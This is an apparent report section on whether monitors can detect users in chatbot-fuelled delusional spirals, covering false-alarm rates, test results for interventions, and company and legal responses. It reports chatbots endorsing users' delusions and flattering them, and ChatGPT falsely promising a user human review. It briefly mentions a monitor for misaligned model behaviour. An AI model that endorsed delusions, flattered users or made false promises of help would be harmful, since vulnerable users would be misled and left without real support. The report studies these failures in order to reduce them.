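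An overall error rate can hide differences between groups of users. Suppose one user in ten often writes in religious language, and a monitor wrongly flags 14% of those users' harmless conversations but only 4% of everyone else's. If everyone has the same number of harmless conversations, the overall false-positive rate is 0.1 × 14% + 0.9 × 4%, or 5%. A monitor that wrongly flagged 5% of each group's harmless conversations would have the same overall rate, even though the first monitor's false-positive rate is 3.5 times as high for users who often write in religious language as for everyone else.

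The scores also need separate testing in each language. *Cross-linguistic benchmarking of NLP metrics for psychosis research* aims to check whether common language markers of psychosis are valid across languages, and argues that they need this testing before real-world use. DelusionScore was trained on posts from mainly English-speaking forums, and the call-centre study used Polish. Neither result shows how a monitor will perform in Arabic or Hindi.

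Comparing each user's messages with their own earlier ones would avoid flagging a minister who writes every week about being chosen by God. It would still flag a recent convert, or someone who wrote almost entirely about resurrection in the week before Easter, because their language has changed, even though they may be well.

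## How many alarms would be false?

If delusional spirals are rare enough, almost all of a monitor's alarms will be false, even if it seldom flags a harmless message. The share of alarms that are false therefore depends as much on how common spirals are as on the quality of the scores.

### OpenAI's estimate of the base rate

The main public estimate, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), is that around 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applies the first percentage to roughly 800 million weekly users, which gives about 560,000 people.

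OpenAI wrote a detailed taxonomy of the signs and used it to measure real traffic, but it does not describe the detector or give its precision and recall. It calls the result an initial analysis that "may change materially" and warns that small differences in measurement can greatly affect numbers this low.

The detector's own mistakes are one reason for the warning:

share flagged = recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)

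A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.05% would flag 0.05% of users even if all of them were well, so false positives could make up most of OpenAI's 0.07% estimate. OpenAI does not say whether it corrected for this. The estimate could also be too low for this report's purpose, because it counts only possible emergencies, and a person in a delusional spiral may seem calm.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer figure. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) deals only with suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and gives no rate for psychosis or mania. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of health records at a large medical centre, which linked chatbots to worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of mental health patients, but that fraction can't be applied to all users. Sharma and colleagues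 found that fewer than one conversation in a thousand on Claude.ai had severe potential to distort beliefs, but this rate describes a risk in the conversation, not signs of illness in the user.

### From error rates to false alarms

DelusionScore has a recall of 0.88, and its precision implies a false-positive rate of about 5.6% if half the test posts were delusion-related. Shimgekar and colleagues also report a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of ordinary posts correctly left unflagged) of 0.93, which implies a false-positive rate of only 2%. The two measures would imply the same rate only if about a quarter of the posts were delusion-related, so it is safest to use the whole range from 2% to 5.6%.

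Precision then follows from the base rate:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The table applies this to a million messages, of which 100 show signs of psychosis or mania.

| | False-positive rate 2% | False-positive rate 5.6% |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 88 | 88 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 19,998 | 55,994 |
| Flags that are right | 1 in 228 | 1 in 637 |

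OpenAI's base rate of 0.01% is rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.015%. At a false-positive rate of 2%, that range alone moves the share of alarms that are correct between about 1 in 460 and 1 in 150.

If a monitor gave one verdict per user per week, a larger share of its flags would be correct, because the base rate for users is seven times as high. With the same error rates, between 1 in 92 and 1 in 33 flagged users would be true cases. Even in the better case, the monitor would wrongly flag about 16 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users every week.

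These results are probably optimistic for DelusionScore, which wrongly flagged about 32% of ordinary messages in the simulated conversations. At that rate, about 1 flag in 3,600 would be right. An LLM judge that sees some context may not solve the problem. When Mehta and colleagues compared their judge with the majority view of three people, it had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.80 on users' messages. If those values hold for all their logs, the judge wrongly flagged about 6% of the harmless messages. With that error rate and OpenAI's base rate, about 1 flag in 700 would be right. The judge would probably do better in general traffic, because ordinary users' messages should be easier to recognize as harmless than harmless messages from people in a spiral. The three people agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.53), so it is unclear how much better any judge could match them.

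For half the flags to be right at the message base rate, a monitor with a recall of 0.88 would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, or one false flag in roughly 11,000 harmless messages. By a standard rule of thumb, if a test produces no false flags in *n* harmless messages, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. To show that a monitor is this good, a developer would therefore need to test it on about 34,000 harmless messages without a single false flag. DelusionScore's test included about 375 ordinary posts, so even no false flags would have shown only that the rate was probably below 0.8%.

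The cascade's precision on the delusion logs is a poor guide to its precision on ordinary traffic, because the behaviour it detects is much more common in those logs. The cascade probably flagged about 0.4% of everyday replies, 40 times the share of messages that OpenAI associates with psychosis or mania. If a company treated each flag as a sign of illness, at most 1 in 40 could be right, even if the cascade missed no cases.

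### Waiting for several flags

Since a spiral lasts for many messages, a monitor could wait to raise an alarm until it has flagged three messages in a row. Suppose, for simplicity, that 0.01% of three-message runs come from users who show signs throughout, and that errors are independent. Recall falls from 88% to 0.88³, or 68%, while the false-positive rate falls from 2% to 0.02³, or 0.0008%. Precision rises from less than half a percent to about 90%. If the false-positive rate for each message were 5.6%, precision would reach only 28%.

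The flags have to be close together. In a harmless conversation of 100 user messages, a monitor with a 2% false-positive rate has a 32% chance of producing at least three false flags, but less than a 0.1% chance of producing three in a row.

Errors are rarely independent, though. If a monitor misreads one page of a novel whose narrator believes he is the Messiah, it will probably misread the next page too, because the writing will be similar. Akpinar and colleagues measured lifts of 3.6 to 7.3 in the delusion logs, but these are only a rough guide to how false flags cluster in users' messages, because they cover correct flags as well as mistakes and describe chatbots' replies.

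The table shows how much clustering of false flags could matter. Every row has the same 2% false-positive rate for single messages and 68% recall. In the middle rows, each false flag multiplies the chance of another on the next message. In the last row, the monitor flags 80% of the messages from 1% of harmless users and 1.2% of the messages from the rest.

| How false flags occur | Harmless runs of three flagged | Precision |
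|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.0008% | 90% |
| 3.6 times as likely after a false flag | 0.010% | 40% |
| 7.3 times as likely after a false flag | 0.043% | 14% |
| Concentrated in 1% of users | 0.51% | 1.3% |

In the last case, waiting for more flags hardly improves precision. Requiring ten flags in a row would raise it only to about 2.5%, and recall would drop to 28% if misses are independent. If misses also repeat, recall would fall less, but the monitor would keep missing the same people.

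A second check reduces false alarms more if it fails for different reasons from the first. Asking whether the user is writing fiction could prevent a false alarm about a novelist, but scoring another page of the novel would repeat the error. Combining a score for the user's language with one for the chatbot's replies may help less than it seems to, because a fantasy game can raise both scores.

### What harmless users write

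Fiction and role-play are probably among the largest sources of false alarms. Mehta and colleagues rightly told their judge not to count figurative, hypothetical, narrative or joking statements, but the three preceding messages the judge was given will often not show that the conversation is fiction or role-play.

DelusionScore has a related weakness with fiction. In the simulated conversations, the score for a theme with keywords such as "scene", "story" and "character" rose over the turns in the delusion group with all three chatbots. The theme's score stayed almost flat in the comparison group, so storytelling alone did not produce the rise. But a person with a history of unusual beliefs may also want to write a story, and a monitor of this kind would be especially likely to raise a false alarm about that person.

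Worship causes false alarms partly because religious language overlaps with the definitions of delusion. The guidelines that Chen and colleagues gave their annotators and models define religious delusions as "beliefs involving divine authority, supernatural missions, spiritual transformation" or demonic forces. Taken literally, this covers a large share of prayers. The definition of grandiosity, a belief in one's exceptional abilities, fame, power, identity or destiny, also fits an Olympic champion whose belief in their abilities is accurate.

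Even a small category like this can produce more false flags than true ones. If one message in a thousand is devotional and the monitor flags a tenth of those, it would produce 100 false flags per million messages and catch 88 true cases. The 100 doesn't include false flags on other kinds of messages.

Pasted text creates a different problem, because the sender didn't write it. It might be a patient's letter pasted by a nurse, a mystic's diary pasted by a student, or a woman's chatbot messages pasted by her worried husband. A developer could set the monitor to ignore long pasted passages, but it would then also ignore the messages that some users in the Stanford logs pasted at the start of a new conversation to revive an old companion.

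Jokes are usually short, so a rule that requires several flags should filter out many of them, except running jokes. Ordinary elation lasts longer. A new parent may sleep four hours a night, write at three in the morning and say that nothing will ever be the same, and someone newly engaged may be just as excited. Emotional intensity would rise steeply in both conversations even if neither contained anything grandiose, which is another reason to score intensity and grandiosity separately. Waiting a few days would clear most of these users, but it would also delay the alarm for someone becoming manic.

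### When the discovery is real

Claims of a scientific breakthrough, at least from someone with no training in the field, used to be fairly good evidence that something had gone wrong, but they are weaker evidence now. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve a problem that had defeated leading mathematicians. Nature adds that he had not been to university and that the solution used a strategy that surprised specialists. In Dartmouth's *Student Ideates with AI on a Longstanding Math Problem* (2026), the student Grayzel says AI could open research to "citizen mathematicians" like himself. The mathematician Terence Tao and other reviewers verified Grayzel's solution to another open problem, but noted that the AI may have drawn on earlier attempts.

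Professionals' discoveries can sound just as implausible. On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a Harvard mathematician who also works at Anthropic, announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture was false. According to 观察者网's *87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么* (2026), a Chinese news commentary, he thanked a good friend, the AI model Claude Fable, who had kept working through the World Cup final. Out of context, a message saying that an AI friend had disproved an 87-year-old conjecture during a football match would score highly for both grandiosity and certainty.

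It was also easy to check. The conjecture concerns maps that move each point of a space to a new position using polynomials. It holds that if such a map changes small volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, it can be reversed, so it never sends two points to the same place. Claude Fable found this map in three dimensions:

*P* = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*Q* = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

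*R* = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The factor is −2 everywhere, and the minus sign means the map also reverses orientation. Yet the points (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) both go to (0, 2, 0), as anyone can confirm by substituting the numbers. A monitor could have cleared Alpöge in seconds by checking the claim, but not by scoring only the tone. Few claims are this easy to test. Allan Brooks's theory of time and number, for example, was too vague to check by substitution.

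A claim of a scientific breakthrough becomes weaker evidence of illness as more healthy people make it. Moore and colleagues found novel pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, in nine of their nineteen users' logs, so this example assumes that half of the 0.07% of users with signs of psychosis or mania claim a breakthrough. The rates for healthy users are invented. If one healthy user in 100,000 makes such a claim, 97% of claimants show signs of illness. If AI tools raise that rate to one in 10,000, the share falls to 78%, and at one in 1,000 it is 26%.

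Many of those healthy claimants will be wrong because they trusted a chatbot's faulty proof, which is a mistake and not a delusion. We may learn more from how a person responds to checking than from the claim itself. Price's and Grayzel's solutions went to people who could find errors in them. Brooks also asked for checks, but for weeks he got them mostly from the chatbot he had built the theory with.

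### The spirals a monitor would miss

With a recall of 0.88, the monitor would miss about 67,000 of the 560,000 weekly users in The Decoder's calculation. It would be more likely to miss users whose messages seem calm and ordinary. For example, a user who calmly asks for help formatting the equations in a letter to a space agency shows little emotion, and the equations may resemble ordinary physics.

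Judging by the themes in the Stanford logs, such cases seem common. Of the nineteen users, nine had pseudoscientific theories and nine discussed AI sentience, but only four felt they had supernatural powers and only three felt watched. A monitor designed to detect persecution and mystical powers could miss many of the others. Sharma and colleagues found that the most common subject of potentially distorted beliefs was what other people think or intend. A user can become steadily more certain that their sister is hiding something without using any grand or mystical words.

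Slow changes are also easy to miss. OpenAI acknowledges in its May 2026 update that signals can be subtle, spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversations. To address this, it uses short safety summaries that carry relevant facts from one conversation to the next for a limited time, but so far only for self-harm and harm to others. Relying on medical history would also miss many cases. In the health records that Dolan describes, 61% of the cases involved people in their first episode of psychosis, many of whom would have had no earlier diagnosis to disclose.

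Misses are much harder to count than false alarms. Reviewers can count false alarms by reading the flagged messages, but to find misses they have to read messages that the monitor passed. At OpenAI's base rate and a recall of 0.88, the monitor would miss twelve cases in a million messages, so a reviewer would read about 83,000 unflagged messages for each miss found. Akpinar and colleagues checked only flagged replies in their outside data, so they give no recall there.

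### Setting the threshold by the cost of a mistake

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. Let *p* be the chance that the flag is right, *B* the benefit of acting on a correct flag, and *C* the harm of acting on a false one. Acting does more good than harm on average if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means that *p* must exceed:

*C* ÷ (*C* + *B*)

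A gentle reply, in which the chatbot asks how the user has been sleeping and declines to praise the theory, requires a much lower chance that the alarm is right than a call to a relative does. The values here are invented, and one unit is the annoyance caused by one misplaced gentle reply. If a gentle reply does 300 units of good for someone in a spiral, the required chance is 1 ÷ 301, or 0.33%. A call might do 1,000 units of good when the alarm is right. When it is wrong, a mother or former husband hears that a healthy person may be psychotic, which could damage trust or affect a custody dispute. If that harm is 2,000 units, the required chance is 2,000 ÷ 3,000, or 67%.

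| Evidence | Chance it is right | Gentle reply? | Call to a relative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag, false-positive rate 5.6% | 0.16% | No | No |
| One flag, false-positive rate 2% | 0.44% | Yes | No |
| Three flags, errors concentrated in 1% of users | 1.3% | Yes | No |
| Three flags, false flags 7.3 times as likely after another | 14% | Yes | No |
| Three flags, independent errors | 90% | Yes | Yes |

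The call is justified only if errors are independent, which is unrealistic. The gentle reply is justified in most rows, though only narrowly after a single flag, and complaints from users whom ChatGPT and Claude misjudged suggest that the harm from a misplaced reply is not trivial. That harm also grows with repetition. At a false-positive rate of 2%, someone who sends fifty messages a week would get about one misplaced gentle reply a week, while the novelist might get one on nearly every page. Limiting the reply to once per conversation would reduce the harm.

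ChatGPT's adult users can already name someone, such as a friend or relative, for OpenAI to notify if they appear to be at serious risk of harming themselves (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). The feature does not cover delusions or mania. Trained staff review every case before a notification goes out, which should make false alarms less likely. A false alarm also does less harm because the user chose the contact and the message contains no chat details. OpenAI still warns that a notification may not always reflect what the person is going through.

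Human review of delusional spirals on that model would be very expensive. A monitor with DelusionScore's recall and a 2% false-positive rate would flag about 16.5 million ChatGPT users a week. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take more than 34,000 people working full time, and nearly all the private conversations they read would belong to users who were well. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that already cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. A company would therefore have to reserve human review for a small fraction of the flags and respond to the rest automatically. Those automatic responses would have to be mild, because they would be wrong hundreds of times for each time they were right.

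## Can an alarm trigger a response that helps?

A company that accepts hundreds of false alarms for every true one needs evidence that its response to the true one helps. Possible responses range from a change the user may never notice to a message to a friend of the user.

| Response | What the user would notice | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the chatbot the user's score | Perhaps more cautious replies | Simulated conversations |
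| A grounding reply | The chatbot questions the belief and asks about sleep or food | Simulations; ChatGPT and Claude also aim for it |
| A break prompt | A suggestion to stop for a while | ChatGPT, in very long sessions |
| A different model | Perhaps a change of tone | ChatGPT, in sensitive conversations |
| A fresh context | The chatbot no longer has the earlier conversation | An idea that the Brooks case suggests |
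| Ending the chat | No more replies | Some Claude models |
| Human review | Nothing at first | ChatGPT, for threats to others and some self-harm alerts |
| Contacting someone the user named | A friend or relative gets in touch | ChatGPT, for self-harm |

### Telling the chatbot the score

Shimgekar and colleagues tested the mildest of these. After each message from a simulated user, a program calculated the message's DelusionScore and added it to the chatbot's instructions, with a request to respond "accordingly". The instructions did not explain the scale or describe a suitable reply. The table gives the delusion group's slopes per turn, with and without the matching that had strongly affected the original rise.

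| Chatbot | Matched, no score shown | Matched, score shown | Unmatched, no score shown | Unmatched, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.021 | −0.019 | −0.001 | −0.025 |
| LLaMA-8B | +0.018 | −0.019 | +0.014 | −0.012 |
| Qwen-8B | +0.020 | −0.017 | +0.004 | −0.009 |

The scores fell with every chatbot, even without the matching, although the effect was then smaller. In one example, a user believed a website's moderators were targeting him because they had updated the site just after he posted. Without the score, the chatbot asked whether he had noticed other signs that they were watching him. With the score, it said it could not confirm what the moderators intended and offered to explain how moderation works and how to appeal.

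The café conversation also went differently, with the user's scores never rising above 0.47 and ending at 0.21, whereas they had climbed to 0.90 in the original version. When the user wrote that the café almost felt like a memory, the chatbot explained that a picture can start to feel that way if someone has imagined it often enough, and the user's next message began with "Maybe". A real person who had held the belief for weeks might not have given way so easily.

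The experiment is also circular, because the researchers measured success with the same score they had shown the chatbot. The chatbot doesn't write the user's messages, but it can steer the conversation towards subjects that get a low DelusionScore. If it had asked the café user about rent and coffee suppliers, the score would probably have fallen even if the user remained certain that the café existed.

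Human labels on 100 of the conversations reduce this problem. Judging by the reported recall, the labellers saw a decline in about 90% of the conversations in which the chatbot had received the score, and in about 14% of the others. The decline is therefore not just an error of the classifier. But the labellers were judging the language of a simulated user, and nobody can check whether a simulated user still believes something.

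The researchers did not give any chatbot a false score or one from another conversation, so it is unclear whether the monitor's scores helped more than random numbers would have. The word "delusion" appeared in the instructions at every turn, and the chatbots may have reacted to that word rather than the score.

The researchers also showed scores only to chatbots talking to the delusion group. The ordinary conversation about a paycheck had opened with a slightly higher score than the café conversation. A chatbot shown that score might have answered a harmless remark about pay as cautiously as it answered the café user.

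### Noticing distress and acting on it

Clinicians who treat psychosis try to acknowledge a patient's distress without agreeing with the belief behind it. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) tested whether six chatbots could do the same. Drawing on 40 real cases in which a chatbot had reinforced a delusion, they had a language model write 30 fictional users. Some believed the chatbot was conscious or godlike, some had become emotionally dependent on it, and some believed they had a spiritual mission.

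Each simulated user had two versions of the conversation, one with distress alone and one with the same distress and a delusion. A conversation had 16 turns, each a user message and its reply. The user was calm at first, became mildly and then moderately distressed, and in the last four turns talked about self-harm, suicide or harming someone else. An LLM judge checked whether each reply directed the user to professional or social support. Its safety ratings agreed fairly well with those of human raters.

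The largest difference came from OLMo-3-7B, a small open model. In the last four turns, it suggested support in 37.2% of its replies to users who were only distressed, but in 8.3% of its replies to users who also had a delusion. This 4.5-fold drop is the study's headline figure. Two other open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, also suggested support less often when the user had a delusion.

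GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B did so more often. GPT-5.5 and Claude also endorsed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53% to 61% for the three weaker models. A leading commercial chatbot may therefore not have the 4.5-fold problem.

Aquilina and colleagues argue that the weaker models recognise distress but fail to act on it. When prompted to rate the user's distress before replying, the models rated it as moderate in 94% to 100% of the final turns without a delusion and in 88% to 99% of those with one. However, the 4.5-fold drop comes from conversations without that prompt, and a model that can rate distress when prompted may not take it into account otherwise. This matters because an alarm could help a model that has missed the distress but would do less for one that has detected it but failed to act on it.

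The researchers tested this by asking four open models to assess distress before every reply. In conversations without a delusion, the prompt cut the odds of a reply that enabled harm to 0.36 times their usual value. With a delusion, those odds were multiplied by a further 2.69:

0.36 × 2.69 ≈ 0.97

The benefit therefore almost entirely disappeared. Aquilina and colleagues write that the prompt "backfires", but that overstates the result, since the replies were no more harmful than without it.

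A likely reason is that the chatbot had already accepted too much of the user's story. In conversations involving a delusion, chatbots suggested support less often after longer runs of replies that accepted the user's premises (a correlation of −0.44). In conversations without a delusion, the correlation was slightly positive (0.26). Aquilina and colleagues call this accumulated acceptance "narrative debt". The correlations don't prove that earlier agreement makes a chatbot less likely to suggest support later, but they are a reason to respond early, before many such replies have accumulated.

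A cautious response can also seem cold. In conversations involving a delusion, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 2 for dismissing the user's emotions, and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.38. Human raters agreed poorly on this measure, so the gap is uncertain. A real gap would matter because a user who feels dismissed can take the same theory to a more agreeable chatbot.

### Whether an alarm beats a fixed instruction

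The prompt that worked best in *Lost in Delusion* had models first judge whether the user held delusional beliefs, then write themselves advice on how to reply. It was the only prompt that clearly reduced endorsement of delusions. It also made the models more likely to suggest support, but the odds that they did so were still about 30% lower with a delusion than without one.

The first part is in effect an alarm, and each model had to supply its own. Qwen3-30B-A3B did this well, with an F1 score of 0.87. OLMo-3-7B scored only 0.33 and missed 80% of the messages that contained a delusion. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly found delusions in 62% of the messages from users who were only distressed. A company could avoid these errors by having a stronger model judge the messages.

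A simpler option is to give the model the same safety instruction at every turn, without an alarm. In the same study, this also made the four models more likely to suggest support. With the two-part prompt, the odds of endorsing a delusion were 0.40 times what the prompt's effect in distress-only conversations would predict, and with the fixed instruction they were 0.60 times the equivalent prediction. Only the first figure was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two prompts differ, and the researchers did not compare them directly.

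Liu, Zheng and colleagues, in *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, compared periodic grounding prompts with a single safety instruction in a pilot presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Nine simulated users each had three 12-turn conversations with a chatbot. The chatbot received the grounding prompts in one conversation, an instruction setting out the character it should adopt in another, and neither in the third. Two language models then rated how far the chatbot had confirmed unsupported beliefs in each of the 27 conversations, on a scale from −1 to 4.

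Periodic grounding lowered the rating by 0.55 points compared with no intervention. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance, since only four of the 512 ways to assign signs to the differences between the nine pairs of conversations, including the observed one, give an average difference at least this large (*p* = 4/512 = 0.0078). But periodic grounding and the single instruction differed by only 0.03 points, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.18.

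The judges did not see the intervention prompts, but the replies contained some clues. A simple program correctly identified which of the three versions it was given from the chatbot's style in 56% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing. The pilot is also too short to show what happens after hundreds of messages, when a single instruction at the start may have lost much of its influence. Anthropic tried to solve that problem by repeating instructions in its long conversation reminder, which, like the pilot, did not use an alarm.

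The clearest test of a response triggered by an alarm comes from suicide prevention. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) describe a system built by Sword Health, the health company where most of them work. A small classifier reads each user message together with the conversation so far and flags possible risk. A reasoning model then checks the flagged messages to exclude figures of speech and accounts of past events. If it confirms the risk, the chatbot receives a protocol for handling a crisis.

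At that point the researchers split each simulated conversation into two branches with the same history, and only one used the protocol from then on. Psychologists who did not know there were two versions then rated the replies.

| Chatbot | Proper response without the protocol | Proper response with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-chat | 62.9% | 88.5% |

The alarm flagged 92% of the risky conversations and 15% of the safe ones. In 21% of the risky conversations, its first warning came at least two turns after the psychologists'. The psychologists' definition of a proper response included questions about the risk and suitable crisis resources, which is roughly what such a protocol provides. The improvement therefore mainly shows that a chatbot will follow good instructions when it gets them at the right moment.

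The same design could test responses to grandiosity, but someone would have to write the protocol. Suicide prevention has established screening questions and crisis lines, but it is much less clear how a chatbot should respond to a user who is happy, doesn't want help and wants to keep working on a theory.

### Thirty days of worsening beliefs

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) examines how chatbots behave over a longer period without an added alarm. The researchers wrote 30 daily messages from a stressed, isolated man who sleeps badly and grows more suspicious of technology. Over the month, he moves from mild odd experiences to psychotic ideas, some of them about the chatbot. The researchers sent the same messages to fifteen models in November and December 2025. Four trained psychology students rated whether each reply treated the situation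 as a possible mental health problem ("clinical framing"). The table shows eight of the models.

| Chatbot | First clinical framing | Stable clinical framing | Days with advice to step away from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 5 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | Day 10 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Day 21 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Day 14 | Day 24 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Day 21 | Day 22 | 9 |
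| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Day 26 | Never | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Never | 0 |

Sterna and colleagues describe four patterns of response. Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the user as ill very early and told him to leave. The two GPT-5.1 models detected the problem but offered themselves as the source of help. A middle group, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, detected it late or inconsistently. Gemini 2.5 Pro and three others went along with the delusion all month and became more emotionally supportive as the user got worse.

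Claude Opus 4.5 does not fit any of these paths well. It recognised the problem early and on 23 days advised the user to step away, but it kept a warm tone. The raters agreed poorly about emotional support, so the warmth is less certain than the advice. Still, the combination suggests that a chatbot can comfort people and also send them elsewhere.

The study had only one conversation per model, and the user's messages were fixed in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 told the man to step away on day 3, and he came back on day 4 because the script required it. The results show which chatbots gave the advice but not whether anyone would take it. The study also had no script in which a tired man worries about technology and then recovers, so it cannot distinguish early recognition from a false alarm.

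On the last day, Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation. Anthropic had introduced that ability to protect the model's welfare, not the user's. Ending a chat stops the flattery but leaves a frightened person without a reply. He can also open a new conversation immediately.

### Changing the model or the history

ChatGPT's router can send a sensitive conversation to a reasoning model. In the 30-day test, however, OpenAI's reasoning model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, took a week longer than GPT-5.1 Instant to start framing the problem in clinical terms. One conversation with each model is too little to rank them, but the result shows that a company should test a model on long delusional conversations before routing people to it.

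The conversation's history may matter more than the choice of model. Gemini responded skeptically to Allan Brooks's story only when it was given the story without the earlier conversation. In *DelusionEval*, adding hundreds of earlier messages made GPT-5.4 worse at discouraging self-harm. These results suggest a flagged conversation could go to a copy of the model without the earlier messages.

That copy would still need some account of what the user believes, which can cause problems. When Aquilina and colleagues had models summarise the conversation before each reply, the models' odds of suggesting support fell to 0.61 times the usual value. The models also seemed to endorse delusions more often, possibly because the summaries repeated them. A safer summary would state what the user believes, what evidence there is for it and how long he has gone without sleep, without retelling the story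 from his point of view.

Someone who has spent weeks with a named companion may also experience a fresh context as the companion's death. Some users in the Stanford logs had already prepared messages to bring their companion back.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have deployed

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but many messages later give an answer that broke its rules. It also described a user who, after two nights without sleep, enthusiastically says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might have treated this as play and explored the idea. OpenAI planned an update to make ChatGPT explain the danger of sleep loss and recommend rest first.

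That is a grounding reply to something close to mania, and OpenAI released an update along these lines in October. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* lists psychosis and mania among the update's main subjects. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that, in OpenAI's automated tests, the updated model followed the company's guidelines on psychosis and mania in 92% of cases, compared with 27% for the earlier version. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the earlier version was certain to score poorly. The figures also measure only the model's replies, not what happened to users.

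Since GPT-5.1, OpenAI's pre-release checks have included tests for signs of delusions, psychosis and mania. Such tests can improve the chatbot's ordinary replies without a live monitor.

ChatGPT also suggests breaks during very long sessions. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation, traces the idea to the study of heavy users that OpenAI conducted with the MIT Media Lab. Some employees thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company adopted the suggestion only months later, after reports of severe harm. The prompt depends only on session length, so it doesn't require a guess about the user's health. It might help someone who has lost track of time, but a person who believes he is saving the world has a strong reason to dismiss it.

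OpenAI's most ambitious system assesses risk across a whole conversation and from one conversation to the next. OpenAI explained in May 2026 that a model trained for the task writes short safety summaries, which ChatGPT uses only when they are relevant to a serious concern. The company tested the whole update on difficult conversations that simulate high-risk situations.

| Test | Self-harm | Harm to others |
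|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% more safe responses | 16% more |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% more | 52% more |

OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a mistake in a summary could affect later conversations. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

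The method would suit delusional spirals, but OpenAI has not extended it to them. The possible extensions it names are biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the danger is apparent only from the whole conversation. Those tests also concern self-harm and violence.

The same system card shows that the computing power required need not rule out live monitoring. OpenAI runs a monitor for misaligned behaviour whenever GPT-6 Astra uses tools for outside customers, even though this takes significant computing power. That monitor looks for cases where the model exceeds its authority, such as by breaking security rules. Checking whether a model has repeatedly told a user that he is a genius would be a different task, but it probably wouldn't need more computing power.

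Anthropic's results suggest that progress on self-harm doesn't automatically carry over to delusions. *Protecting well-being of users* describes tests in which newer models took over older conversations from the company's work on suicide and self-harm, some of which earlier versions of Claude had handled badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of them, up from 36% for Opus 4.1. In a similar test on sycophancy, Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of the conversations. The two tests differ in how many conversations needed correcting, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

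For more serious cases, OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature can involve another person with the user's agreement. The contact must accept an invitation within a week. OpenAI aims to have its reviewers assess each alert in under an hour. Before any message goes out, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start the conversation. This gives the user a chance to speak to the contact first, which may be the most useful part of the design.

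A version for mania would need an optional delay, so that removing a contact takes effect only after a week or two. Users can otherwise remove their contact at any time, and someone who becomes manic may well do so because he feels better than ever. People who have had earlier episodes might want to choose the delay in advance.

A chatbot also must not tell users about such a system unless it exists. ChatGPT falsely promised Brooks human review, and a user who believes a promise like that may stop looking for help elsewhere.

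### What the law requires

In December 2025, 42 US attorneys general wrote to thirteen AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to test for such outputs before releasing a model, allow independent audits, and publish how quickly they detect and respond to problems. They also asked them to notify users exposed to harmful outputs. Under that policy, OpenAI might have told Brooks that the praise was unfounded, though probably only after he had been harmed.

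The "delusional outputs" in the letter are the chatbot's replies, so a company could do most of this without scoring the user's language. Attorneys general can sue under existing consumer protection laws, so companies have a reason to take the letter seriously even though it is not a law.

The laws that do require a response are narrower. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including referral to crisis services. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, has a similar requirement and also requires operators to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. Neither law requires a protocol for delusions or mania. The reminder might help someone who thinks the chatbot is alive, but Brooks knew he was talking to a program.

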